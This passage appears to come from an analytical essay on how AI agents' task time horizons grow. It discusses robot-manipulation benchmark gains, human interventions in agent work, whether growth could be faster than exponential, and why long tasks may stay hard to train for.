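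These figures give only a rough estimate of growth, because Anthropic reported them for its own models and some of the scores may not be simple success rates.

### The jump in robot manipulation

The largest gain in the table is on RoboDojo Sim, in which a model controls a simulated two-arm robot from camera images. Scores rose from 27.6% to 64.9% in Anthropic's internal runs at the highest available effort. Under the chain model, this gain would require a much smaller improvement per step. On a task with ten equally difficult steps, accuracy per step would have to rise from about 88% to 96%.

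A general improvement in coherence still probably doesn't explain the whole jump. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5% on FrontierSWE, not far behind Fable 5.2's 69.9%, but only 29.8% on the robot test. A model can evidently be good at long software tasks and still do badly with a robot. A general improvement in vision doesn't explain the difference either, since Astra scored 71.0% on reading charts, close to Fable 5.2's 73.4%.

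More training on robots would explain the result better, which favours the knowledge explanation. But Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's claim that the model is also better at controlling physical robots on tasks it was not explicitly trained for. The claim does not specify how much training the model had on other robot tasks, from which its skill could have carried over. The harness may also have mattered, because Anthropic ran the tests and AgencyBench showed that models can do much better in a harness that suits them.

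The robot score also covers only part of what a robot needs. *ControlHarbor* describes a harness in which the agent calls ready-made tools for perception and motion. The platform calculates the joint angles needed to bring the gripper to a chosen point and carries out the movement. Most of the remaining failures were slipping grasps, which begin below the level the agent controls, so a language model with better knowledge, planning or coherence would not necessarily prevent them.

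### Slower progress on real work

Results from inside AI companies are less encouraging than benchmark results. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had needed human intervention on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. If agents completed 60% of such tasks, including those with human help, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30% alone. Counting assisted successes would therefore overstate the agents' time horizon.

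Each human intervention is also an informal test of what the agent lacked. A person who tells the agent which dataset is corrupt supplies knowledge, one who tells it to abandon an approach supplies a plan, and one who reminds it of a forgotten requirement restores coherence. A count of interventions doesn't distinguish these cases. If OpenAI sorted the interventions for each new model by what the person supplied, it would have a better test of the three explanations than the success rate.

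Naam reads OpenAI's figures as showing that the 80% horizon on its real research tasks has stayed flat while the horizon on METR's tasks has risen. This counts against the simplest coherence explanation, which predicts that fewer slips should lengthen the horizon on every kind of task. Knowledge could explain the difference, because OpenAI's systems contain many local facts that METR's self-contained tasks leave out. Judgement about what a colleague wants could also explain it.

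However, people choose which tasks to give an agent. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder jobs of the same length and describe those jobs less carefully, so the success rate could stay flat. METR avoids this problem by keeping its tasks fixed, but those tasks are less realistic. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR scored the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. OpenAI could separate changes in the agents from changes in the tasks only by running new models on tasks saved from earlier months, much as DELEGATE-52 gave old and new models the same documents to edit.

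### Could horizons grow faster than exponentially?

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that each doubling of the time horizon may be easier than the last, because longer tasks require few new skills. An agent that can work on a project for a month must already be able to keep notes, check its work and recover from setbacks, so a two-month project may require little more. Moving from a one-minute task to a one-hour task, however, may require the agent to learn all these skills.

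Even a small saving at each doubling has a large effect in the end. Suppose that the first doubling takes *D* months and every later one takes a fraction *r* of the time before it. Then *n* doublings take

*D* × (1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*) months

As *n* increases, *r*^*n* shrinks towards zero, and the total approaches *D* / (1 − *r*). If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months. The table compares this accelerating growth with steady exponential growth, starting from a horizon of 16 hours.

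| After | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 128 hours | about 170 hours |
| 24 months | 1,024 hours | about 6,600 hours |
| 36 months | 8,192 hours | about 60 million hours |

The last figure is about 30,000 years of full-time work, and no one has timed a task that long. In practice, it would mean that length no longer limited the agent. The difference after one year is much smaller than METR's uncertainty about Claude Mythos Preview, so even a year of accurate new results might not show which curve is right.

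The record so far is ambiguous. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which would reach an infinite horizon at a definite date. Growth has since been faster than the original trend, but a one-time change in how companies train models could also explain that. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicts that it will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing power. While that share is small, a company can increase it quickly by moving computing power from other uses. Once the share is large, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total computing power.

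Nguyen and Fithian's analysis makes the AI Futures argument more precise. They fitted a curve that converts a task's human time into its difficulty for AI. Where the curve is flat, longer tasks are not much harder for models, so a small gain in ability produces a large gain in time horizon. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the AI Futures argument is right, the curve will flatten again for very long tasks. The flat stretch shows that this can happen, but above 30 minutes difficulty has so far risen fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship will stay the same beyond that.

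If companies halve the rate of unrepaired errors at regular intervals, the horizon doubles at regular intervals, which is exponential growth. It grows faster than that only if the error rate falls faster. For instance, if accuracy per step rose by one point each year, from 97% to 98% to 99%, the 50% horizon would grow from 23 steps to 34 to 69, and would become unlimited at 100%. Sinha and colleagues show that the horizon can still grow exponentially while gains in accuracy shrink, which is closer to how benchmark scores usually improve near their ceiling.

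### Why long tasks may stay hard

One reply to the AI Futures argument is that long training tasks are scarce. Each one needs a realistic project, a working environment and a reliable way to score the result. METR had difficulty measuring how long humans take on even its 31 longest tasks, which suggests how much work such tasks require, and a company training a model would want many more of them.

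Feedback on long tasks is also slow and expensive. Anthropic says one of its engineers had Fable 5.2 design a prototype operating system, and the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents over eight days to do it. A company that repeated such a job back to back would complete about 45 runs a year, each ending in a single result. It could do many runs at once, but it would have to pay for the computing power of each. A pass or fail after eight days also gives little indication of which of the thousands of earlier decisions caused it.

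The need for local knowledge is a more direct objection to the claim that longer tasks need few new skills. Over two months, an engineer learns which sensor reads high, which colleague knows the old software and which shortcuts have failed before. An agent can finish a one-hour task without learning much of this, but on a two-month project it may have to discover these facts, remember them and notice when they change. If so, Patel's continual learning is a new skill that long tasks require. Models might still need to acquire it only once, in which case horizons might grow slowly for a time and then very quickly.

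Many long jobs have no automatic check. A program can test whether an operating system boots, but not whether a research question was worth two months of work. The agents that wrote papers for Kirgis and colleagues had days left over, yet experts rejected their work. To reward good work on jobs like these, developers must rely on human judges, who are slow, or on model judges, which may miss the same flaws as the agent.

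These replies matter less if coherence is the main limit. A company can train a model on many short, checkable tasks, and any reduction in slips should carry over to longer ones. The replies matter much more if agents need judgement or local facts that only long projects teach. Researchers could test this by training an agent only on tasks of up to an hour, then giving it versions of the same work lasting ten and a hundred hours, once with all the necessary facts and once without. If the agent with the facts succeeded on the longest version almost as often as on the shortest, the AI Futures argument would gain its strongest support so far. If it needed a person to redirect it every few hours, longer tasks would evidently require skills that the short ones had not taught.
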